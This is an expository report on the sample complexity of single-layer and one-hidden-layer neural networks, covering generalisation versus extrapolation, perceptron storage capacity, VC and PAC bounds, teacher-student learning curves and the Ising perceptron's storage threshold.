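# How much training data a single-layer neural network needs before it generalises or extrapolates

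## What do generalising, interpolating and extrapolating mean for a single-layer network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using examples, each of which pairs an input with the correct output. The trained network then computes outputs for new inputs. Whether those outputs are correct depends on how many examples were used in training and on where the new inputs come from. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs on a thousand daytime photographs may do well on new daytime photographs but badly on night ones. Training it on ten thousand more daytime photographs may do little to improve its accuracy on night ones.

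Researchers do not all use the words generalisation, interpolation and extrapolation in the same way. It is easier to define them for the smallest networks, where one can check most claims by hand. Throughout, n is the number of training examples, and d is the number of coordinates, or numbers, in each input.

### Networks with no hidden layer and with one

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the sign of the total:

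f(x) = sign(w·x + b)

Here w·x is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with one product for each of the d coordinates. The output is +1 or −1, so the perceptron sorts inputs into two classes. The boundary between the classes is where w·x + b equals zero. Training can shift and tilt this boundary, but it is always flat (a line when d is 2, a plane when d is 3). A network like this, whose inputs feed the output directly through one set of weights, is called a single-layer network. Without the sign function, the same formula outputs a number instead of a class, and fitting it to data is ordinary linear regression.

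A perceptron's flat boundary severely limits what it can learn. Suppose it must output +1 at the corners of a square where exactly one coordinate is 1, which are (0,1) and (1,0), but not at (0,0) or (1,1). The first two corners require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The other two require b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. No weights satisfy both, however many training examples there are.

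A one-hidden-layer network escapes the limit by placing k intermediate units between input and output. Each hidden unit forms its own weighted sum and passes it through a fixed curve σ, the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₖσ(wₖ·x + bₖ) + c

Each of w₁ to wₖ is now a list of d weights. The two activation functions that matter most here are the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Two ReLU units are enough for the square, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 at the corners (0,1) and (1,0) and 0 at the other two.

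Papers count layers differently, so the same one-hidden-layer network is described in several ways. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, count only hidden layers, so they give it depth one and call it shallow. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) counts two layers because the input layer computes nothing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, also call it a two-layer network. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, include the input layer and count three. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (2023) calls it "one-layer", a name that elsewhere usually means the perceptron.

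### Training error and test error

Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function, for instance the squared difference (f(x) − y)² between the output and the correct answer y, measures how wrong the network is on one example, and the average loss over the n training examples is the training error. Gradient descent works out how the training error would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. (The perceptron needs a rule of its own, because the sign function is flat except where it jumps, and a flat function gives gradient descent no direction to follow.)

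A low training error is weak evidence that a network will predict well on new examples. A lookup table that stores every training example and outputs zero for everything else has no training error, but it is useless. The average loss on new examples is a better measure. Petersen and Zech call it the risk, and their definition assumes that the training examples and the new ones are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. In practice, researchers estimate the risk by the test error, which is the average loss on examples kept out of training. A network generalises when it predicts correctly on examples outside its training set. It has overfitted when its risk is much larger than its training error.

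### Three kinds of new input

That assumption of a single distribution covers only new inputs drawn from the same source as the training examples. Much of the theory of generalisation concerns this case.

A new input may also lie outside the convex hull of the training inputs. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) gives the standard definition of the convex hull as the set of all weighted averages of the points, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. For points on a line, the hull is the stretch from the smallest to the largest, and for points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band around them.

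An input may also lie outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs the distribution can produce. The support depends only on the distribution, while the hull depends on the particular sample, so an input can be inside one and outside the other. Suppose the distribution is uniform from −3 to 3 and the sample runs from −2.8 to 2.9. A new draw of 2.95 is outside the hull but inside the support. With n examples, a new draw falls outside the hull with probability 2/(n + 1), the chance that the newest of n + 1 numbers is the smallest or the largest, so on a line more data soon make this rare. With hundreds of coordinates it is the normal case, as *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues. If the distribution instead produces only numbers from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3, zero is outside the support but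 inside the hull of almost any sample.

So a point outside the hull is not necessarily strange, as *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) also stresses. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) says that points outside the hull are usually harder than points inside, but that a model may well do better on a point just outside the hull, close to known examples, than on a point inside where examples are sparse.

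Defining extrapolation by the support also has a weakness, because a point inside the support can still be far from every example. A bell curve can produce any number, so its support is the whole number line, yet a sample of a thousand will seldom contain a value more than four standard deviations from the mean. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) distinguishes the definition by support from a data-centred one, common in the study of extremes, in which a point is extreme relative to the range of the available sample. From here on, extrapolation means prediction outside the support unless the text specifies the hull.

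Xu and colleagues turn the definition by support into a number. Let g be the true function, let D be the support of the training distribution, and let P be some distribution over inputs outside D. The extrapolation error of a trained network f is the expected loss under P:

extrapolation error = E[ℓ(f(x), g(x))], with x drawn from P

where ℓ is the loss and E the average over the draws. The number depends on P, and somebody has to choose P. A network may have a small extrapolation error just past the edge of its data and an enormous one farther out. Nor can anyone estimate it from held-out examples in the usual way, since these come from D and P puts all its weight elsewhere.

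The training data can leave part of a single-layer network's output on such inputs undetermined. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and let x₂ be zero in every training example. The slope of the squared loss with respect to w₂ is 2(f(x) − y)x₂, which is always zero, so gradient descent never moves w₂ from its random starting value, however many of these examples there are. For a new input with x₂ = 5, the output includes five times that random value. Ord uses a separate term, hyperpolation, for prediction in a direction along which the data do not vary.

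### Two meanings of interpolation

Interpolation has two unrelated meanings. In the geometric sense, the opposite of extrapolation, a network interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines both terms by the hull and reports finding no earlier definition in the machine-learning literature. The other sense comes from numerical analysis, where an interpolating curve passes through every data point. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) uses this sense in its subtitle, which mentions "rules that interpolate". In the same sense, models with zero training loss are said to be in the "interpolation regime".

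Balestriero and colleagues caution against confusing the two senses of interpolation. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) explains that they are independent because a training set has a convex hull whether or not the model fits the training points. A network can match every training example and still face an input far outside the hull. In this report, "exact fit" means zero training error, and "inside the hull" means that an input lies within the convex hull of the training set.

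### One curve and two new inputs

The function y = x² shows the difference in a few lines of arithmetic. Take seven training inputs, the whole numbers from −3 to 3, with outputs 9, 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 and 9. This network with six ReLU units fits them exactly:

f(x) = 9 − 5·ReLU(x + 3) + 2·ReLU(x + 2) + 2·ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

The network's graph joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. At 1.5 it outputs 2.5, while the true value is 2.25. No unit adds a corner beyond the data, so the last line continues straight, and at 6 the network outputs 24, while the true value is 36.

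More examples fix only one of these errors. Suppose the inputs are closer together and the network, which has more units to match, again joins neighbouring points.

| Training examples between −3 and 3 | Largest error between −3 and 3 | Output at 6 (true value 36) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.25 | 24 |
| 61 | 0.0025 | 26.7 |
| 601 | 0.000025 | 26.97 |

Inside the interval the error falls with the square of the spacing. At 6 the output approaches 27, the height of the straight line that touches the parabola at x = 3, and the error never drops below 9. (Even the good news is for one coordinate only. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, note that 100 evenly spaced points cover a unit interval at a spacing of 0.01, while a five-dimensional cube needs ten billion.)

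A more basic problem than the network's straight-line extrapolation is that the training examples do not determine its output outside their range. If we add the unit q·ReLU(x − 4) to the seven-point network, the new unit outputs zero at every training input, so the fit stays exact for every value of q, but the output at 6 becomes 24 + 2q. That output is correct when q = 6 and zero when q = −12. Gradient descent leaves q at its initial value because the gradient for this unit is zero at every training input.

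*Optimal Extrapolation Bounds for Sparse Fourier Sums* (2026) states that, for broad classes of models, a small error on an interval carries no information about the error outside it, so any guarantee there requires an added assumption. The paper assumes that both the signal and the model are sums of a limited number of waves, and it then bounds the error just beyond the interval. Engelke and colleagues describe another assumption, that the derivatives of the true function are no larger outside the support than inside. For x², the examples alone set no limits on the value at x = 6. The second derivative of x² is 2, so the assumption keeps the second derivative between −2 and 2 outside the support. Any such curve that leaves x = 3 with the parabola's height and slope must pass between 18 and 36 at x = 6, which is still a wide range.

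### The universal approximation theorem

The best-known theorem about one-hidden-layer networks may seem to contradict this. George Cybenko and others proved versions of it for particular activation functions in the late 1980s, and Leshno and colleagues then found the general condition. Let σ be any activation function that is piecewise continuous and bounded on every bounded interval. Then σ is not a polynomial if and only if, for every continuous function g, every closed and bounded region K of the input space and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a one-hidden-layer network f with |f(x) − g(x)| < ε at every x in K. Polynomials fail because if σ has degree m, a weighted sum of any number of hidden units is a polynomial of degree at most m, and such polynomials cannot come close to every continuous function. The theorem also depends on the network having biases. With σ(z) = sin z and no biases,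 every network is an odd function, so none can approximate the cosine on the interval from −1 to 1.

Readers tend to forget the region K. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* calls it a common misconception that networks can uniformly approximate every continuous function on the whole space. In general, they can do so only for inputs below some size fixed in advance. The parabola x² is a simple counterexample. Far enough from zero, the output of a ReLU network with one input follows a straight line and that of a sigmoid network is nearly constant, so the gap between either output and x² grows without limit, whatever the weights. The same paper proves that networks can uniformly approximate every continuous function that approaches zero at infinity, even on the whole space.

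The theorem also does not involve n. It guarantees that suitable weights exist but does not bound the number of hidden units required, and Leshno and colleagues state explicitly that their paper does not concern learning. If anything, the theorem is discouraging for extrapolation. If K is the interval from −3 to 6, one continuous function on K is x² throughout, and another equals x² up to 3 and then falls to zero at 6. Networks can approximate both as closely as one likes, so a class of networks that can fit any continuous curve within the range of the data can also follow any continuous curve beyond it.

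Training still shapes how a network behaves outside the range of its data. Xu and colleagues observe that gradient descent favours some of the networks that fit the data over others, a tendency called implicit bias. In their experiments, ReLU networks trained on curves such as the parabola continued in nearly straight lines almost as soon as the data stopped.

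## How many examples does a network with no hidden layer need before it predicts new ones?

A perceptron that makes no errors on its training examples may have found a rule that also holds for new inputs, or it may have had so few examples that it could have fitted any set of labels. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many labels a perceptron can store.

### Storing arbitrary labels

There are 2ⁿ ways to label n inputs with +1 or −1. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many of these labellings a perceptron can reproduce when each input has d coordinates. He considered a perceptron without a bias, so its boundary passes through the origin. He also assumed that the inputs are in general position, which means that no d of them lie on one flat boundary through the origin. Inputs drawn at random from a bell curve satisfy this with probability one.

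Write C(n, d) for the number of reproducible labellings, and add one more input. Every reproducible labelling of the old inputs extends to the new one in at least one way, since any perceptron that produces it also gives the new input some label. It extends in both ways exactly when one of the boundaries that produce it passes through the new input, because a slight tilt then puts that input on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(n, d−1) labellings are of this kind. Hence

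C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)

A single input can receive either label, so C(1, d) = 2, and the recursion leads to Cover's formula:

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

Here (m choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of m. When each input has three coordinates, the network can reproduce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labellings of four inputs and 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 labellings of six.

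| Inputs (d = 3) | All labellings | Reproducible labellings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 5 | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 50% |
| 9 | 512 | 74 | 14% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 134 | 3% |

The two labellings that fail at four inputs can be found from a linear equation relating the inputs. Any four vectors u₁ to u₄ in three dimensions satisfy a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃ + a₄u₄ = 0, and in general position none of the coefficients is zero. Suppose the labels have the same signs as the coefficients. A perceptron with weights w that reproduced them would make each product aᵢ(w·uᵢ) positive, but the products add up to zero. So no perceptron can produce this labelling or its opposite.

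The share is exactly one half at n = 2d for every d, because the formula adds up the first half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients. As d grows, the share falls more steeply around this point. With 1,000 coordinates, a perceptron can reproduce 99% of all labellings of 1,900 inputs but only 1.5% of the labellings of 2,100. So for large d, a perceptron can store about 2d random labels, or two per weight.

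A training method may fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. Horner and Kühn (1996) compare two methods in *Neural Networks*, a review of work by physicists. The Hebb rule adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and uses the sum as the weight vector. When the network is tested on a training example, that example's own term in the sum pushes the output towards the right label, while the other n − 1 terms act as noise. The noise makes the output wrong with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds √(d/n), which is 16% at n = d. The perceptron rule goes through the examples repeatedly and changes the weights only after a mistake, by adding the misclassified input times its label. If any weights reproduce all the labels, this rule finds such weights after finitely many changes.

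Cover's count includes labellings that a perceptron can reproduce only with some inputs very close to the boundary. In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner asked a more demanding question. Suppose every input must lie on the correct side at a distance of at least κ, the margin. What share of all weight vectors achieves this for random labels? Chen and Mourrat (2026), in *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models*, define the storage capacity as the largest ratio n/d at which such weights typically exist. For inputs with standard normal coordinates, Gardner's value is

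n/d = 1 / E[(z + κ)₊²]

where z is a standard normal number, E is the average over z, and the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. A margin of zero gives 2, in agreement with Cover, and a margin of 1 gives only 0.52. Gardner used a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered materials, the replica method. Mathematicians have since proved the result for all margins of zero or more. According to Huang (2024), in *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron*, the proofs rely on the fact that for such margins the search for weights is a convex optimisation problem.

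A perceptron can fit any labels on up to d examples in general position, and when d is large it can fit almost any labels on up to nearly 2d examples. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were replaced by coin tosses, training would still end with zero errors. A perfect fit to so few examples is therefore not evidence that the perceptron has found a rule.

Cover's recursion also shows when the examples begin to determine the labels of new inputs. A new input is ambiguous if two perceptrons both fit all the examples but label it differently. If every labelling that a perceptron can reproduce is equally likely, the probability that a new input is ambiguous is C(n, d−1)/C(n, d). With three coordinates and six examples, it is 12/32, or 37.5%. For large d, the probability stays close to 1 until n = 2d and then falls as 1/(n/d − 1), reaching 10% at n = 11d.

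### Guarantees for any source of examples

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis extended the storage limit to any type of classifier with the VC dimension, which is the largest n for which that type of classifier can produce all 2ⁿ labellings of some set of n inputs. By Cover's count, it is d for a perceptron without a bias and d + 1 for one with a bias, since the bias acts like the weight of an extra coordinate that always equals 1. A perceptron with a bias therefore has a VC dimension of three in the plane, which is consistent with the previous section, where no perceptron could produce one of the labellings of a square's four corners.

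The VC dimension can be used to calculate a number of examples that is enough for any source of inputs. Suppose some perceptron labels every input from the source correctly, and call a perceptron bad if its error on new inputs is above ε. A single bad perceptron fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. But there are infinitely many bad perceptrons, and any of them might fit the examples by luck.

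Vapnik and Chervonenkis dealt with this by imagining a second batch of n examples. A bad perceptron that fits the first batch will probably make at least εn/2 mistakes on the second. Now pool the two batches and split them again at random. All of those mistakes fall into the second batch with probability at most 2^(−εn/2). On 2n inputs, perceptrons can produce at most C(2n, d) different labellings, so there are only that many cases to add up. Once n is at least 8/ε, this gives

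P(some bad perceptron fits all n examples) ≤ 2 · C(2n, d) · 2^(−εn/2)

Beyond the storage limit, C(2n, d) grows only like a power of n, while the last factor shrinks exponentially. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the bound falls below 1% at about 2.8 million examples. For an acceptable failure probability δ, the required n is of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. Guarantees of this form are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

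This bound holds for every perceptron that fits the examples, but a particular choice can do better. The maximum-margin perceptron places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training inputs. If we train it on n + 1 examples, at most d of them are needed to fix the boundary. Removing any other example and retraining leaves the boundary unchanged, so at most d of the n + 1 possible removals can leave a perceptron that mislabels the removed example. Since any of the n + 1 examples could equally well have been the new one, the expected error after n examples is at most d/(n + 1). With 1,000 coordinates, the expected error is at most 1% after 100,000 examples, for any source that some perceptron without a bias labels correctly.

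No learning method can improve on the order of d/ε examples for every source. Suppose each input has one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The 1 falls on each of the last d − 1 coordinates with probability 1/n, and usually falls on the first. Each label then reveals only the sign of one weight. After n examples, each rare coordinate is still unseen with a probability of about 0.37. If the signs are random, any method can only guess the unseen ones, so its expected error is at least half of 0.37 × (d − 1)/n, or about 0.18 d/n. With 1,000 coordinates, an error of 1% therefore requires at least 18,000 examples.

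These figures are for cases where some perceptron can label every example from the source correctly. If none can, getting within ε of the best perceptron's error rate takes on the order of d/ε² examples in the worst case.

A network with no hidden layer can need far fewer examples than its number of input coordinates, d, suggests if the inputs lie away from the boundary between classes. Suppose no input is longer than R, and some weight vector v of length 1 puts every input on the correct side of the boundary at a distance of at least γ. If the perceptron rule starts with weights w = 0, each mistake raises v·w by at least γ and the squared length of w by at most R². After M mistakes, v·w is at least Mγ and the length of w is at most R√M. Since v·w cannot exceed the length of w, M is at most (R/γ)², regardless of d. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the rule makes at most 100 mistakes even if each input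 has a million coordinates, so its average error rate over a single pass through 10,000 examples is at most 1%.

### Learning from a teacher

Physicists usually replace the worst case by a typical one. In the teacher-student model, one perceptron with fixed weights, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second perceptron, the student, learns from these labels. Let the coordinates of the inputs be independent standard normal numbers. Only the directions of the two weight vectors matter. In the plane that contains both vectors, the projection of a random input is equally likely to point in any direction. Teacher and student disagree when it falls into one of two wedges, each as wide as the angle θ between the vectors. The two wedges take up 2θ of the full 2π, so the error on new inputs is

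error = θ/π

An error of 1% thus corresponds to an angle of 1.8 degrees.

For the Hebb rule, Horner and Kühn obtain the whole learning curve from this picture. Split each training input into a part along the teacher's weight vector and a part at right angles to it. Once one has multiplied the input by its label, the part along the teacher is always positive, with an average of √(2/π), so n examples add up to n√(2/π). The parts at right angles point in random directions, and their sum is a random walk of length about √(nd). The ratio of the two lengths is the tangent of θ, so

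error = (1/π) · arctan √(πd/(2n))

The Hebb rule's error on new examples is 29% at n = d, 12% at n = 10d and 4% at n = 100d. At n = d, a perceptron is within its storage limit and can fit any labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict new examples. Yet the Hebb rule already predicts clearly better than chance there, because the labels come from a perceptron and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. For large n the error is about 0.40 √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many examples.

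A student that fits all the examples improves faster than one trained with the Hebb rule, which averages over noise, so its error falls only as 1/√n. A new example narrows the choice of weights only if perceptrons that fit the earlier examples disagree about it. Such inputs lie in thin wedges near the boundary, so at angle θ about nθ/π of n examples are informative. Determining d weights takes on the order of d informative examples, so the error θ/π is on the order of d/n.

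To get the constant, draw two perceptrons at random from all those that fit the examples, and let q be the cosine of the angle between them. If the teacher's direction was itself random, the examples offer no way to distinguish the teacher from another such draw. The cosine between student and teacher is therefore also q. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved a general formula for models of this kind, in the limit where n and d grow in a fixed proportion. For real-valued random weights it reduces to a condition on q:

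q = (2n/d) · E[φ(t)²/H(t)], with t = z√(q/(1−q))

Here z is a standard normal number, φ is the height of the bell curve at t, and H is the probability that a standard normal number exceeds t. When n is much larger than d, q is close to 1, and only values of z near zero contribute to the average, which is about 0.399 × 0.903 × √(1−q). This gives √(1−q) ≈ 1.39 d/n. The angle whose cosine is q is about √(2(1−q)), and dividing it by π gives an error of about 0.62 d/n. Horner and Kühn quote the same constant.

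The best possible prediction takes a majority vote among all perceptrons that fit the examples. Horner and Kühn state that a single perceptron cannot implement this Bayes-optimal vote, but Barbier and colleagues find that a perceptron built from the average of all the fitting weight vectors matches it. Their result holds in the limit of many coordinates, where the votes on a new input spread symmetrically around the averaged perceptron's answer. The cosine between the average and the teacher is √q, so the angle between them is smaller by a factor of √2 than for a typical fitting perceptron, and the error is about 0.44 d/n.

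Horner and Kühn quote an error rate of 0.57 d/n for the maximum-margin student, but a direct calculation gives 0.50 d/n. At a small angle θ to the teacher, some student reaches a margin of κ as long as n · E[(κ − |u| − θz)₊²] ≤ dθ², where u and z are independent standard normal numbers. The largest κ that meets this condition occurs at θ ≈ 1.57 d/n, and dividing this angle by π gives the error rate of 0.50 d/n.

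| Student | Error for large n | Examples for 1% error (d = 1,000) | Examples for 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebb rule | 0.40 √(d/n) | 1,590,000 | 159,000,000 |
| Random perceptron that fits all examples | 0.62 d/n | 62,000 | 620,000 |
| Maximum-margin perceptron | 0.50 d/n | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Bayes-optimal vote | 0.44 d/n | 44,000 | 440,000 |

With 1,000 weights, a perceptron that merely fits its examples needs about 62,000 of them to reach 1% error, more than 30 times the number of random labels it could store. Even the best possible method needs 44,000. For real-valued weights, Barbier and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm, generalised approximate message passing (GAMP), matches the best possible method at every ratio of examples to weights, in the limit of many weights. GAMP keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for each weight and updates both repeatedly.

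### Weights of plus or minus 1

If every weight must be +1 or −1, physicists call the network an Ising perceptron, after a model of magnets whose atoms point up or down. The restriction leaves 2^d possible weight vectors instead of infinitely many, and it changes both the storage limit and the learning curve.

Counting weight vectors shows that the network can store at most d random labels. Each of the 2^d vectors reproduces n random labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average 2^(d−n) vectors reproduce all of them. This average falls below 1 when n exceeds d and soon becomes negligible. The true limit is lower because, as Huang explains, a typical data set has exponentially fewer solutions than the average. Rare data sets with very many solutions dominate the average.

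Gardner and her colleague Bernard Derrida first applied the replica method to this case and got a result that violated the simple bound, as *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019) recounts. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard found a consistent answer, about 0.833d. It comes from an estimate of the typical number of solutions. Let S be the logarithm of that number divided by d. Then

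S = E[ln(2 cosh(z√ψ))] + (n/d) · E[ln H(z√(q/(1−q)))] − ψ(1−q)/2

where q measures how similar two typical solutions are, ψ measures how strongly the examples push on each weight, and a pair of equations fixes both. Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026), in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron*, derive the formula by enlarging the network step by step. The first term is the effect of adding one weight, the second is the effect of adding n/d examples, and the third corrects for the overlap between these two steps. Without any examples S equals ln 2, which corresponds to all 2^d weight vectors. It falls as n grows, and the Krauth–Mézard threshold is the ratio n/d at which it reaches zero.

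Proving that this threshold is correct took 37 years. In the late 1990s, Jeong Han Kim and James Roche, and independently Michel Talagrand, showed that the limit is strictly below d. Kim and Roche gave an explicit bound of 0.9963d. In *Capacity Lower Bound for the Ising Perceptron* (2018), Ding and Sun proved that the network can store at least 0.833d labels with a probability that stays above zero, provided that a certain function of one variable has its maximum where numerical plots place it. Later work raised that probability to nearly 1. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) gives an unconditional upper bound of 0.847d.

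The matching upper bound was harder to prove because it has to rule out all solutions at once, whereas a lower bound only requires showing that some convenient subset of solutions is not empty. Huang proved the upper bound, again subject to a condition, this time on a function of two variables. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) completed the proof in July 2026 by verifying both conditions with ball arithmetic, in which a computer carries a guaranteed error bound along with every number. The storage limit is 0.8330786d, both for bell-curve inputs and for inputs whose coordinates are random signs. With 1,000 weights the network can store about 833 random labels, compared with 2,000 for real-valued weights.

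When a student network learns from a teacher and both have real-valued weights, the student's error shrinks gradually and never reaches zero. If both have weights of ±1, the smallest achievable error drops abruptly to zero at n ≈ 1.249d. The physicist Géza Györgyi predicted this drop in 1990, and Barbier and colleagues proved it.

Counting the students that could be confused with the teacher shows why there is a jump. If a student differs from the teacher in a fraction f of its weights, the cosine of the angle between them is 1 − 2f, so its error is arccos(1 − 2f)/π. For small f this is roughly (2/π)√f, which is much larger than f. With 1,000 weights, a single wrong one causes an error of 2%. A student with one wrong weight fits 1,249 examples with a probability of about one in a hundred billion, and there are only 1,000 such students. The examples therefore rule out nearly correct students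 early, and the students that remain differ from the teacher in many weights. When the last of these are ruled out, only the teacher is left.

Doing this count for every f gives a threshold for n. About exp(d·h(f)) students differ from the teacher in a fraction f of the weights, where h(f) = −f ln f − (1−f) ln(1−f). Each of them fits all n examples with probability (1 − error)ⁿ. Once n exceeds about 1.45d, the expected number of students that fit every example goes to zero for every f. The last students to be ruled out differ from the teacher in about 15% of the weights. The exact threshold is lower, at 1.249d, because here too a few unusual data sets inflate the average.

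Perfect prediction is impossible below n = d, because d unknown signs contain d bits and each label supplies at most one. Barbier and colleagues also study a different rule, under which the label depends on whether the size of w·x exceeds a cut-off. With the cut-off set so that both labels are equally common, the jump occurs at n = d. Until then, the examples don't help predict the next label, so each label supplies a full bit. With a perceptron, many labels soon become partly predictable from earlier examples, so they supply less than a bit each, and perfect prediction takes 1.249d examples.

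A computer may be unable to find the teacher in reasonable time even when there are enough examples to determine it. Checking all 2^d weight vectors would work but would take far too long for d = 1,000. GAMP is fast but needs about 1.493d examples to predict perfectly. Barbier and colleagues attribute the need for extra examples to the way GAMP improves its estimate. After each round, the overlap between the estimate and the teacher determines how much better the next estimate will be. Between 1.249d and 1.493d examples, this overlap rises to an intermediate value and stays there, although the correct weights would be a better solution. They knew of no efficient algorithm that does better in this range and were inclined to think that none exists.

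### Why the typical case can be so much easier

When each weight is +1 or −1, the worst-case bound is far higher than the number of examples typically needed. A network with d weights has only 2^d candidate settings, so one can add up the probabilities that each bad candidate fits the examples by luck. The sum shows that (d ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for any source, where ε is the error and δ is the risk of failure. With 1,000 weights, an error of 1% and a 1% risk of failure, that is about 70,000 examples, and an error of 0.1% takes ten times as many. In the teacher-student model, an efficient algorithm can predict with practically no error from about 1,500 examples for the same number of weights.

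The difference comes from the inputs. When all coordinates are random, every label depends on all d weights, so one wrong weight produces many wrong labels. In the earlier source, each input has only one nonzero coordinate, so each label depends on a single weight. A wrong weight on a rare coordinate affects only one new input in n, and only examples where that coordinate is nonzero can reveal it. The argument used only the signs of the weights, so its lower bound of 0.18 d/n also applies to weights of ±1. Because the worst case includes such sources, the worst-case error cannot jump to zero.

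For real-valued weights, the worst-case and teacher-student approaches nearly agree. When d is 1,000, no method can guarantee an average error of 1% with fewer than about 44,000 examples, because a worst-case guarantee must also cover the teacher-student source. The maximum-margin perceptron guarantees this error with 100,000. The figure of 2.8 million is much larger because it covers every perceptron that fits the examples, with 99% confidence, and because its proof gives a loose bound.

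All of these numbers are for new inputs that come from the same source as the examples. A student with real-valued weights and an error of 1% still mislabels every input in the two wedges between its boundary and the teacher's, so its error would be 100% if a new source placed all its inputs there. A student with weights of ±1 that has passed the jump has exactly the teacher's weights, so it labels every input as the teacher would, including inputs the training source could never produce. But this also requires the true rule to be a perceptron with weights of ±1 across all inputs.

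## Does a network need more examples than it has weights?

A perceptron with d weights needs on the order of d/ε examples to bring its error on new inputs down to ε. If the same rule held for every network, one with 10,000 weights would need about 100,000 examples for an error of 10%, and one with a billion weights would need about ten billion. Yet engineers often train networks with far more weights than training examples, and many of these networks predict well. There is evidence that the rule is too pessimistic, and also that the number of weights is the wrong thing to count.

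### Counting weights

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, extended the perceptron's guarantee to networks of threshold units, in which the outputs of some perceptrons are the inputs of others. Let W be the number of weights, thresholds included, and N the number of units. A single unit with w weights can label n inputs in at most (en/w)^w ways, where e is about 2.718. The labels from all the units together determine the network's output, so the network can produce at most the product of these numbers, which is no more than (eNn/W)^W. This grows only like a power of n, so the argument that Vapnik and Chervonenkis used for one perceptron works here too. Suppose that

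n ≥ (32W/ε) · ln(32N/ε)

and that the trained network is right on at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of its n examples. Then its error on new inputs from the same source is at most ε, except with a probability below 8e^(−1.5W).

In a network with 98 inputs and 100 hidden units, each hidden unit has 98 input weights, a threshold and an output weight. The output unit also has a threshold, so the network has 10,001 weights, counting thresholds, and 101 units. For an error of 10%, the formula gives 33 million examples, or about 3,300 per weight.

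For networks with one hidden layer, Baum and Haussler also proved that some sources require on the order of W/ε examples. Two hidden units with parallel boundaries can enclose a thin slice of the input space that contains up to 98 chosen inputs and no others. The 100 hidden units form 50 such pairs, which can isolate up to 4,900 inputs. Among any 9,800 inputs, the rarer label occurs at most 4,900 times, so the network can reproduce every labelling of 9,800 inputs in general position. If a source produces only these inputs and labels them arbitrarily, knowing some of the labels doesn't help predict the rest. The constants in the proof imply that, for any training method that uses fewer than about 3,060 examples, there is a source for which the error has at least a 1% chance of exceeding 10%.

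The gap between 3,060 and 33 million is wide. Baum and Haussler expected the true constants to be close to 1, which gives ten examples per weight at 10% error. The engineer Bernard Widrow had suggested the same ratio as a rule of thumb, and they thought it worked fairly well in practice. But 3,060 is less than a third of the number of weights, so their theorem does not rule out learning from fewer examples than weights at 10% error.

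They also showed that unused weights add little to the number of examples needed. If a network with 101 units has a million connections, but all except about 10,000 of its weights are zero after training, then 77 million examples are enough, compared with 3.3 billion when every weight is in use.

In *Sample Size Requirements For Feedforward Neural Networks*, Turmon and Fine worked out a related bound for a network with a VC dimension of 50, so it can label at most 50 inputs in every possible way. According to the bound, keeping the training error within 0.1 of the true error takes 68,000 examples. They said this was orders of magnitude more than practitioners needed for such simple networks.

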